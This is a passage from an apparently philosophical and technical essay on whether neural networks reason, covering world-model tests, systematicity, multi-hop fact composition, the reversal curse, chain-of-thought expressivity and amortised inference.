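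Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's coordinates at 450 times, with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. However, the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and did not mention force. The models had surely read Newton's law many times, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied, which is a different problem from not knowing it.

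### A reply about orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the network's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. Its representation of the tokens turned a circular orbit into four blurred clouds of points. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of finding Newton's law of gravitation, which depends on distance.

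They therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A network that could see up to 100 past positions learned to represent the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model. When they let the network see only the current position and the one before it, a probe could read the force almost perfectly instead. The equation of motion explains why this restriction helps:

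```
next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²
```

The network can predict the next position from the previous two if it can calculate the acceleration due to gravity, even though two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly.

This reply shows that transformers can learn to represent force, and that failure in one setup is weak evidence about what they can learn in general. The reply doesn't fully answer the original challenge. Every orbit in the new experiment had a central body of the same mass, so force depended only on the planet's position. If the stars had different masses, as in the earlier experiment, two positions would not be enough to work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not test whether the network uses what the probes found. They acknowledge that a researcher has to know what to probe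 for.

The network with the longer history made more accurate predictions, even though its model was Keplerian. It arguably had a world model, since its activations preserve the geometry of the orbits very well. But the network could not use that geometry alone to predict what would happen if the star lost half its mass. An ellipse describes the path but not its cause, so whether a model is faithful depends partly on which features of the world we have in mind.

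### Collections of local rules

If a network predicts well without a unified model, it may rely on many rules that each cover a small range of cases. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found such "bags of heuristics", one in a transformer trained on Othello and the other in a language model doing arithmetic. For example, given 47 + 36, one rule might favour answers between 80 and 90 when the numbers are close to these, while another might favour answers that end in 3 when the numbers end in 7 and 6. Together the rules pick out 83, although neither adds the numbers.

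In Othello, a local rule might be that a disc changes colour when a player has just moved next to it and certain squares beyond it are occupied. Such rules are compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, because many local rules could work out the board and a later part of the network could then use the result. Finding local rules helps explain how a network arrives at its representation. It doesn't show that the representation is missing, though errors are likely where no rule applies or two rules conflict.

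Vafa and colleagues found signs of such gaps. When they trained one of their Othello networks further to report the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the mistaken board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to do its original task. Their Othello networks were also worse at distinguishing positions with the same legal moves than positions with different ones.

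These networks had still learned a good deal about the board. After further training, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that had not. Yet on the inductive bias probe, the first transformer was no better than the second at treating identical boards alike. The Othello network trained on random games had also done well on compression and distinction a year earlier. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) sensibly concludes that there is no agreed best test for a world model and that different tests can give different results. Correctly predicting which moves are legal is a different ability from learning new facts about the board from a few examples.

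### Pulleys that lift nothing

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, used pulley systems to look for local rules in general-purpose language models. A system with a mechanical advantage of 4 lets a person lift a weight with a quarter of the usual force. The advantage depends on how the rope runs. Systems with more pulleys tend to have a greater advantage, but some pulleys only change the rope's direction. Robertson and Wolff described each system in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, and gave the models only the code.

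In their first study, four models estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 pulley systems, with true values from 1 to 5. They were right between 23% and 26% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Their estimates rose with the true values, and they largely ignored irrelevant details such as ceiling height. But the best predictor of an estimate was the number of pulleys. When the researchers controlled for this and other features, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose significantly with the true advantage. The models seem to have been counting pulleys, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but doesn't determine the mechanical advantage of a particular system.

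The second study paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts. The models picked the working system 81% of the time on average, so they were sensitive to more than the number of pulleys. But their explanations were often wrong. In one case, GPT-4 chose correctly but said the working system had more pulleys, when both had three.

In the third study, the faulty system looked properly connected, but pulling its rope transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged 51% correct, no better than chance. GPT-4o's 55% was slightly above chance, but this was probably luck, because getting a pair right did not make it more likely to get the same pair right with left and right swapped.

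The prompt may have made the last task harder, because it asked which system would move the block "with LESS force", which could mean the force on the rope or on the block. The models are also from 2023 and 2024, and Robertson and Wolff did not give people the same code. Still, the three studies together are a good way to find a model's limits, because each one removed a clue that could have produced the earlier success, until only the path of the rope was left.

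### How much fidelity reasoning requires

People might also do badly on such tests. For a 2002 paper, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write a detailed explanation of how each one worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was weaker for the plots of films and for facts such as the names of capital cities, so it was not just general overconfidence.

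People's mental maps have gaps and contradictions too. In 1978, the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California. Nevada is mostly east of California, but Reno is further west than San Diego. An algorithm that drew a map from such judgements might well produce a few impossible roads. Yet these people appear to be reasoning, because they combine what they know about the cities and states to reach a conclusion, even though it is false.

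This makes it hard to require a model that is faithful throughout its domain. That standard suits some purposes. If scientists hoped to extract an unknown law of nature from a network, for example, a model with errors in unknown places would be of limited use. As a condition for reasoning, though, it would exclude nearly everyone, because people's mental maps contain errors such as misplacing Reno. It would also make whether someone counts as reasoning depend on how widely we draw the domain, since a person's model of their own street may be perfect while their model of the city is poor.

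A weaker standard requires the model to be faithful only where the system uses it. The Othello networks that recover enough of the board to find the legal moves would qualify, as would the shortest-route taxi model on ordinary journeys. This fits the idea that a representation must help explain a system's success. But almost any successful system can pass if we count only the cases in which it succeeds. The table with all 45 answers about the ten towns would pass, because it is accurate wherever anyone uses it. Someone could also defend the taxi model by saying that it was never meant to handle detours, and we would have no grounds under this standard to disagree.

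A more useful question is whether a model is faithful enough to keep working when conditions change and to be corrected when it is wrong. A model can have one of these abilities without the other. The random-route taxi model handles detours very well despite its odd map, while the shortest-route model does not. But neither can be corrected while it gives directions, because its input consists only of a start, a destination and directions, so a user can't tell it that a bridge has closed. A user can tell a language model this, and a researcher could then check whether every route over the bridge changes and the others stay the same. People do quite well by this standard. Someone who can't explain how a zip works notices this when they try, and can learn by looking at one. Someone who sees Reno on a map can correct their other judgements about it.

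No system copes with every change, so anyone who claims that a system reasons about something has to specify which changes matter. A Keplerian network may count as reasoning about the shapes of orbits if it copes with ellipses it has not seen before. To count as reasoning about gravity, it would have to cope with a change in the star's mass. The pulley-counting models would look competent if we changed only the thickness of the rope and the height of the ceiling, but not if we took the rope off one of the pulleys.

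## Testing whether the system combines what it knows

A system can have an accurate model of every part of a domain and still fail to put the parts together. For example, it might know that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but be unable to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. That would be odd in a person, but in 1988 two critics of neural networks argued that we should expect such gaps in those systems.

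### Phrase books and lists

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compare knowing a language with owning a phrase book. A traveller can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But a native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity, and think it also holds for thought, including in animals. They would be surprised by an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Evans's generality constraint is a similar requirement on thinkers, but Fodor and Pylyshyn treat systematicity as a fact that a theory of the mind has to explain.

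Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by saying that thoughts have parts. If the thought that John loves the girl is built from representations of John, loving and the girl, then a mind that can build it has everything it needs to think that the girl loves John. They argued that thoughts in the networks of the 1980s had no such parts, and that each was a separate item, as in a list, so a network could have one thought without the other.

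The same argument applies to inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. People who can draw one inference can also draw others of the same logical form. Someone who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also conclude it from a sentence that names four people. A list-like network doesn't guarantee this. It could draw the conclusion from three names but not from four, or only from premises it learned on a particular day.

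Fodor and Pylyshyn also discuss productivity, the ability to understand indefinitely many new sentences. They base their argument on systematicity instead because a critic can deny that anyone's abilities are unlimited. It is hard to deny that people who understand one of the sentences about John and the girl also understand the other.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a dilemma. Either networks can't match what people do with new combinations, or they can match it only by implementing a system of symbols and rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to the second possibility, but they think the symbols would then explain the mind, and the network would be a detail of how the brain implements them.

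The first half of the dilemma matters more for judging a particular system, because a network that reasons by implementing symbols still reasons. But the dispute about explanation is also useful for designing tests. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes a language with only four sentences, "a R a", "a R b", "b R a" and "b R b", where R is some relation. A speaker could know all four by memorizing them, without combining anything. A test of composition therefore needs combinations that the system can't have memorized.

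### Practising on new languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to have met the challenge. They tested people and a network on small invented languages in which some words stand for coloured circles and others say what to do with the circles:

```
dax                       red
wif                       green
lug                       blue
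dax fep                   red red red
wif blicket dax           green red green
dax kiki lug              blue red
wif blicket dax kiki lug  blue green red green
```

Here "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. The learner has to work out these rules from examples alone. One colour word appears only by itself in the examples, so the test is the first time the learner has to combine it with the other words.

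Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then answered ten new instructions with coloured circles. They were right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had seen. Many of their mistakes came from giving each word exactly one circle, as if every word named a colour.

A network trained on a single language of this kind usually does badly. Lake and Baroni instead trained a small transformer on 100,000 languages, each with its own random words and rules. For each language, the network received the examples and a new instruction as one input and had to produce the circles. This is called meta-learning because the network is trained to work out new languages. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it could only infer the rules from the examples in its input.

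The most successful version correctly followed every instruction in the test given to people when it gave its most probable answer each time. When the researchers sampled from its answers instead, it scored 82.4%, close to people's score, and made similar mistakes. The similar mistakes are weaker evidence than the accuracy, because Lake and Baroni had included human-like mistakes in its training at about the rate people made them.

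The method also worked on two standard tests. In one, the network learns the word "jump" alone and then has to follow instructions like "jump around right twice and walk thrice". It failed more than 99% of the time with ordinary training and 0.22% of the time with meta-learning. But even with meta-learning, it failed every time a test required longer action sequences than it had practised, or new and more complex kinds of sentence.

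Millière and Buckner describe this as a difference between lexical generalisation, which puts known words into familiar structures, and structural generalisation, which builds new structures. On such tests, standard transformers are nearly perfect at lexical generalisation but fail almost completely at structural generalisation. Flaws in the tests may explain some of these failures, because transformers improved a good deal when researchers removed accidental regularities from the training data. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that meta-learning alone lets their network handle a new language only if that language resembles the ones it practised on.

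### Small changes that cause failure

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that its makers had trained only on correct answers. They gave it the same examples but changed the instruction. Suppose "zup" is the word that appears only by itself in the examples. The network could answer instructions of the form "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but often failed when the first word was "dax". Across all the ways of assigning words to colours, the network got the changed instruction right 46% of the time, or 70% if we also accept a second way of grouping the words. Shuffling the examples, which should make no difference, raised these figures to about 64% and 86%.

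The network also failed on other instructions. Of 100 random instructions, it answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours and 25 under none. Accuracy also depended on which colour the network had to use in a new way. With the examples in their original order, accuracy on the "dax" instruction was 62% for green and 16% for yellow.

Another experiment changed how many times "fep" repeats a colour. Every rule in training had produced between two and eight circles, and the network could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. It failed outside that range even when the examples included the correct answer and it only had to copy it. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn "four times" either, although its training had included three and five.

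Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 validation languages had combinations of rules that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which words and colours they use. The network could have memorised those combinations and only had to work out which word went with which rule. In one language, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times", apparently because the only example of the first also contained the second. Its success rate there was 41%, the lowest of the 200 languages, so this case is weak evidence of the network's usual performance.

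The failures with "dax" and yellow are the strongest evidence against the claim of systematicity, because they occur on exactly the sort of language the network had practised. The failure to repeat a colour nine times is closer to what Lake and Baroni had already conceded. Neither set of critics gave the new instructions to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail in the same way, and it is hard to imagine someone who can learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times". However, people might well struggle with some of the longer instructions.

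### Language models and new combinations

A network with 1.4 million parameters is tiny by current standards, so its failures may be weak evidence about large language models. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that these models now compose about as well as people when we judge both by the same standards. They cite a model that wrote a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes, and a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure absent from its training data. They concede that changing capitals or misspelling a word can still alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly, and that a gap between networks and people remains.

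They also reply to the second half of the dilemma. Symbols and rules may describe the problem a mind has to solve, while a network describes how the mind approximately solves it. On this view, the network is more than an implementation detail because it also explains where people depart from the rules.

These examples are impressive but don't isolate composition, because nobody knows exactly which combinations were in the training data. Experiments that control the training combinations are less encouraging. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), the accuracy of image networks fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations of familiar features. Adding more images of the same combinations did not close the gap, though a greater variety of features helped.

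*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* suggests one reason why the evidence is so mixed. A network can learn by changing its weights during training or by using information in its current input while its weights stay fixed. The article finds that networks can combine what they learn from the input even where learning in the weights fails, and that language models trained on large amounts of text can do this too. We should therefore test a system's ability to combine facts in a prompt separately from its ability to combine facts it learned during training.

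### Questions that need two facts

The question about Dallas is a simple test of the second ability. To answer it from separate facts, a system has to go from Dallas to Texas, which the question doesn't mention, and then from Texas to Austin. If the system must answer immediately, it can't write "Texas" down and read it back, so any combining has to happen in its activations.

However, Dallas and Austin often occur in the same texts. A model might say "Austin" because of that, in which case it would get the answer right without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. There are three ways to deal with this:

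- Leave out questions whose first and last terms occur together in the training data.
- Teach the system invented facts, so that the tester controls which names occur together.
- Change the internal representation of the middle term and see whether the answer changes to match.

The tester should also check that the system knows each fact separately. If the system knows both facts for 80 questions out of 100 and answers 60 of those 80 correctly, it combines them 75% of the time. Its failures on the 20 questions where it doesn't know both facts may only reflect missing knowledge.

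Yang and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They searched large collections of text and removed questions whose first and last terms occurred together. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the middle term was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

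Newer models do better. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a test with questions such as which element's atomic number matches Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts are likely to link Tesla and radon in this way. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered about 60% of the two-fact questions correctly without writing any steps, compared with about 10% for GPT-4. This is good evidence that recent models can combine some facts internally, though they still fail on many pairs that a person with the same knowledge could easily work out.

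### Replacing Texas with California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers the question about Dallas. It approximates parts of the model with a network whose units are easier to interpret, and traces which units affected the answer. Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to activate units that make the model say "Austin".

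The researchers then suppressed the units for Texas and activated those for California, without changing the question. The model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements had the same effect, and with British Columbia the model answered "Victoria". We should expect these results if the model first finds a state and then looks up its capital, but they would be hard to explain if it only associated Dallas with Austin.

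But the researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the path through Texas. A model can therefore combine two facts and rely on an association at the same time, just as the variable-tracing network used both its shortcut and its general procedure. The experiment shows that this kind of composition occurs, but not how common it is. It covers a small number of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their methods gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

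### Facts from separate documents

Invented facts give the tester more control. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned language models on facts about fictional people. One document might say whom a person had married, and another where the spouse was born. The models learned both facts. When asked where the person's spouse was born, they often answered correctly if they could write out the intermediate step. Without that step, they did no better than chance. They could answer immediately if both facts had been in the same document or were in the prompt.

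The researchers later revised the paper and its conclusion. In the 2025 version, models still failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and they already knew the other. For example, a model might learn that a fictional person was born in a real city, and combine this with what it already knows about the city. So the original result doesn't show a general inability to combine facts. When a model has learned a fact from a few documents late in training, it may be able to answer direct questions about that fact but not yet use it as a step towards another answer.

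Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found a mechanism that could explain this. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, together with some of the conclusions that follow from them, and continued long after the networks had memorised the training examples. Eventually the networks could also draw new conclusions, but this depended on the task:

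| Task | Example | Facts already used in other combinations | Facts seen only singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Ann's boss is Ben, and Ben's wife is Cat. Who is the wife of Ann's boss? | Success after long training | Failure |
| Comparison | Ann is 41 and Ben is 38. Who is older? | Success after long training | Success after long training |

The difference arises because a transformer works through its layers in order. In the composition task, the early layers find Ben, and the later layers then find Ben's wife. If the fact about Ben's wife is stored only in the early layers, the network can't use it, because the computation has already passed that point. Training favors storing a second copy in the later layers only for facts that have served as the second step in some training example. In the comparison task, the early layers can look up both ages at once, so one copy of each is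 enough. When the researchers made the early and late layers share their weights, the networks became better at composing facts they had seen only on their own.

The position system for the ten towns has the same advantage as comparison, whereas a system that stored only the nine facts about neighbours would have to go through them one by one to connect A with J.

### Facts that work in one direction

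A system can fail to use even a single fact in a new way. Berglund and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model that learns "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

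This could have been because people write about Tom Cruise much more often than about his mother, so the researchers also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Models can answer such questions when the fact is in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for facts in the prompt. They also showed that models generalise better if their further training includes conclusions that a model drew from facts in a prompt.

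The reversal curse is a sign of how a system stores a fact. The position system can't suffer from it, since it works out both that A is west of B and that B is east of A from the same two numbers. A system that gets only one of these right probably has something more like a one-way link from A to B. This conclusion applies only to the fact tested, because a model can have one-way links for obscure parents and also a proper map of Texas.

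### Working out a fact that nobody stated

Sometimes the evidence for a conclusion is spread over many documents, none of which states the conclusion. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, labeled with a code such as "City 50337". One distance only places the city somewhere on a circle, two usually narrow it to two points, and a third can decide between them. After training, the models could often say that the city was Paris, and could answer further questions about it, such as what country it was in, without any of the distances in the prompt.

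The models showed a similar ability with other material. Some learned a function from separate pairs of numbers and could then write out its definition. Others learned from single coin tosses whether a coin was biased. Treutlein and colleagues found this ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated structures.

It isn't obvious when the inference happens in these cases. As training adjusts the weights to predict each distance, the network may come to treat "City 50337" as another name for Paris. In that case, training has combined the evidence before anyone asks a question, so answering is closer to a lookup, as it is in the position system. If training counts as part of the system, we can say that the system drew a conclusion from the distances. If only the trained network counts, its inference starts from "City 50337 is Paris" and leads to further conclusions,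 such as that the city is in France.

### One concept for many questions

If a model can combine its representation of Texas with others, it should be able to use that representation for more than questions about capitals. Lindsey and colleagues found some reuse of this kind when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same units represented smallness and the idea of an opposite in all three languages, while other units determined the language of the answer.

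*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, makes a broader claim in its title. A representation is verbalizable if the model can put its content into words. "Global workspace" comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness, where it means a store whose contents are available to many specialised processes at once. A model with such a workspace would use the same representation for many tasks.

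In the Dallas example, replacing Texas with California once should therefore change the answers to many questions, such as what the state's capital, largest city and neighbours are. If each answer needed its own replacement, the model would be more like the table of 45 answers about the ten towns. The same experiment would show whether the model merely associates Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin, whatever the question. Such a model would say "Austin" even when asked for the state's largest city, which is Houston.

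### What a pass shows under each standard

If a model answers two-fact questions whose first and last terms never appeared together in its training data, and its answers change as they should when someone replaces the middle term, few critics could still say that it looks the answers up. Whether it infers them depends on the standard used for inference.

This more than meets Buckner's standard for reasoning, provided the model uses its answers to guide what it does. By Shea's distinction, the process is mixed. Going from Dallas to Texas is content-specific because the step is reliable only because of what Dallas and Texas are. Passing the result of one lookup to another need not be content-specific. We can test this by checking whether the same mechanism works for other relations, such as a book's author and the author's birthplace.

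Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard is harder to apply, but the step has a suitable form. Texas is the state containing Dallas, and the capital of Texas is Austin, so the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. The step replaces a term with its equal, as the variable-tracing network did. Being able to substitute California for Texas is some evidence that the representation has separable parts. To count as a bare inferential transition, the step would also have to result from a general rule in the model's architecture, and a few successful replacements can't establish that.

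On Wright's view, the model must accept the conclusion for the reason that it accepts the premises. The replacement shows that the middle term affects the answer, as a reason would, but not whether the model accepts anything. Passing the test has almost no bearing on whether the model meets Boghossian's taking condition, which requires it to take the premises to support the conclusion. The model's representation of Texas helps produce the answer, but it doesn't represent the two facts as supporting that answer.

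### From one domain to another

Passing in one domain is also weak evidence that a model would pass in others. If Wang and colleagues' explanation applies to large models, a model can use a fact as the second step only if it has stored the fact where the later layers can reach it. Texts often connect facts through a country or state, so training favors storing their capitals there. Training does much less to favor storing what happened in a particular year there. That would account for the gap between 80% and 5% in Yang and colleagues' results, although they did not test this explanation.

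Meta-learning has a similar limit for a different reason. Lake and Baroni's network learned to combine words by practising on languages of a certain kind, and what it learned fitted those languages so closely that it could not repeat a colour nine times. A person who learns what "three times" means in a game with coloured circles can immediately apply it to claps or steps.

A person seems to have one general ability to combine facts, while a network may have many separate ones that look alike from outside. A model that can name the capital of the state containing Dallas may still fail to combine the fact that a patient takes a certain drug with the fact that this drug is dangerous with grapefruit, and so fail to warn the patient not to eat it. Someone who wants to rely on a model's reasoning about medicines therefore has to test it with questions about medicines.

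## Whether the system works through steps

Reasoning is an activity that takes time and can be interrupted partway through. Having a world model is a state, like owning a map, and a person can own an accurate map for years without working out a single route. So even a perfect world model seems to be the wrong sort of thing to count as reasoning.

This objection defeats the possession reading, which counts an accurate representation as reasoning by itself. The use reading avoids the objection by placing the reasoning in the procedures that operate on the model, but its defenders then have to say which procedures are enough. The position system for the ten towns answers every question with one comparison, and a language model can name the capital of the state containing Dallas in a single pass through its layers. It isn't obvious that either system works out its answer.

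### Reasoning as search

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give a definite answer. They define reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in a question and those in its answer, by way of intermediate concepts. In symbols, a system starts from an input x and passes through a series of states:

```
s1 = f1(x),  s2 = f2(s1),  ...,  sk = fk(sk-1)
stop at the first k for which H(x, sk) = 1
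```

Here each f is a step and H tests whether the search has reached its goal. The system works through steps only if which step it takes next and when it stops both depend on what the earlier steps found. For example, someone looking for the smallest divisor of 15 other than 1 tries 2, then 3, and stops, but for 91 they have to go on to 5 and 7.

Nwadike and colleagues find the same idea in John Locke, who wrote that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly, it searches for other ideas to connect them. When no such search is needed, they call the process memorisation or comprehension. By that standard, the position system doesn't reason, because it makes one comparison whatever the question. A program that went from A to its neighbour B, and so on until it reached J, would have a better claim to be reasoning, although it would give the same answers.

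The definition is useful for designing tests, which is its purpose, but it classifies some cases oddly. Nwadike and colleagues list looking up a file on a computer as an example of search. A program that opens folders until it finds a tax return chooses its steps and stops according to what it finds, yet few people would say that it reasons about tax. Nwadike and colleagues could reply that folders are not concepts, but then the definition depends on an account of concepts that it doesn't give. The definition also seems to exclude the woman who concludes in one step that the streets are wet, though philosophers have few clearer cases of inference.

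### Mathematics without a world model

Some researchers hold that genuine reasoning requires a world model, because a reasoner has to simulate what would happen. Nwadike and colleagues object that this confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. They give mathematics, formal logic and puzzles as counterexamples, where explicit rules are enough and a reasoner doesn't need to learn how the physical world behaves.

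One reply is that a proof also uses a model, namely a model of its own subject. A puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter is a good test of this reply. The player starts with the string MI and may change it in four ways:

1. If the string ends in I, add U.
2. Double everything after the M.
3. Replace III with U.
4. Delete UU.

A simple program can derive MUI by going from MI to MII, then to MIIII, then to MUI. It needs only the current string and the rules, and the string doesn't represent anything outside the game. If rule-governed steps count as reasoning, this looks like reasoning without a world model.

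Hofstadter asked whether the player can ever reach MU. A program that only applies the rules will search forever. A person can stop after noticing that the number of I's is never a multiple of three. The count starts at one, doubling never turns it into a multiple of three, rule 3 subtracts three, and the other rules don't change it. MU has no I's, and zero is a multiple of three, so the player can never reach it. The person's decision to stop depends on her representation of how the whole game works.

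So the reply is right that a model of the subject can guide a search and can even show that the search cannot succeed. Herbert Gelernter used this idea in a geometry program in 1959. The program discarded any intermediate claim that was false in a diagram of the problem, then proved the theorem from the axioms without citing the diagram. But a model that helps someone find a proof need not be part of the proof, and the derivation of MUI is valid without a model.

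Reasoning therefore doesn't require a world model, though reasoning *about the world* still may. The program that derives MUI draws no conclusions about anything else. Nwadike and colleagues add that a system can learn much of the structure of physical domains from text. This doesn't help their case, because a representation learned from text can be a world model too.

### How much work fits into one pass

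If reasoning can take any number of steps, a language model that has to answer immediately is at a disadvantage. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer runs once for each token the model produces. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and the model reads a long list of swaps, such as "swap 2 and 5". Following the ball one swap at a time takes one step per swap, and a long enough list has more swaps than the model has layers.

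The model could try to do the work in parallel. If a frog jumps left and right along an endless row of lily pads, its position is the number of jumps to the right minus the number to the left, so there is no need to follow it jump by jump. Nobody knows a shortcut like this for the cups. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can only solve problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that many simple units can solve in parallel in a fixed number of rounds. Most computer scientists believe that tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects lies outside this class, but nobody has proved it.

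A model that can write before it answers has a way round the limit. After each swap it writes down where the ball is, and the next run through the layers reads this and deals with the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much a model gains from a given amount of writing, where n is the length of the input:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
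| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, though they know of no specific reasoning problem where it helps |
| About n | Simulate any finite automaton, which includes tracking the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A transformer with no limit on how much it writes can simulate any Turing machine, and therefore any computer program, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

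These theorems concern idealised transformers. The proofs of what a transformer can do by writing out steps assume simplified attention, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. In a single pass, a network could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which would handle 1,000 swaps in ten rounds and a million in 20. A model with dozens of layers could therefore handle very long lists in principle. The theorem on single passes implies only that some list will be too long for the model, so it can't show that a particular model is unable to solve a particular ten-step problem without writing out the steps.

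### Answers that training worked out in advance

A network can also avoid a long calculation because its developers did the calculation during training. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines amortised inference as using earlier solutions, or other work done beforehand, to solve later problems faster. "Inference" here means statistical inference, and "amortised" comes from accounting, where companies spread a large cost over many years.

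Astronomers use this method to find colliding neutron stars. The usual way to analyse a gravitational-wave signal is to guess the properties of the two stars, calculate the signal they would produce, compare it with the real one, adjust the guess and repeat. Dax, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning*, report that the fastest full analysis of this kind takes two hours. Their network, trained on simulated signals, estimates all 17 properties, including the masses, distance and sky position, in about a second.

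Each real signal is new, so the network is not looking its answers up. It also doesn't try one hypothesis after another; Dax and colleagues add that step afterwards. They draw many possible answers from the network, calculate how well each explains the data, and give more weight to the better ones. On average, 100 draws from the network were worth between 31 and 49 draws from the exact distribution of answers, depending on the test.

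The two methods differ most when an assumption changes. Someone who does the full calculation can change the assumption about the likely masses and run it again, while a network normally has the old assumption built into its weights. Dax and colleagues partly solved this by training their network under many assumptions about mass, so that astronomers can choose one when a signal arrives, but they had to anticipate that kind of change. The network's training still relies on the assumption that the detectors' noise is steady and follows a bell curve, and the network can't revise this assumption when the noise behaves differently.

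People amortise too, which makes it awkward to say that no amortised answer involves reasoning. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, told people about a hierarchy of officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects, and 0.3 if their superior stays loyal. Suppose that two soldiers under the same captain have both defected:

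```
P(captain defected) = (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.84
P(general defected) ≈ 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3 ≈ 0.64
```

Someone who has worked out the first figure needs only one more step to get the second. Gershman and Goodman asked 146 people a series of such questions. When the simpler question came first, people's answers to the harder one tended to match what their first answers implied, even when those first answers were wrong. The correlation was modest, at 0.28, but disappeared when the harder question came first. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster when the simpler one came first.

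Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2019) go further and propose that people "learn to infer". In their experiment, the mix of questions affected whether people gave too little weight to new evidence or to what they already knew. The mix should not affect someone who did the full calculation each time.

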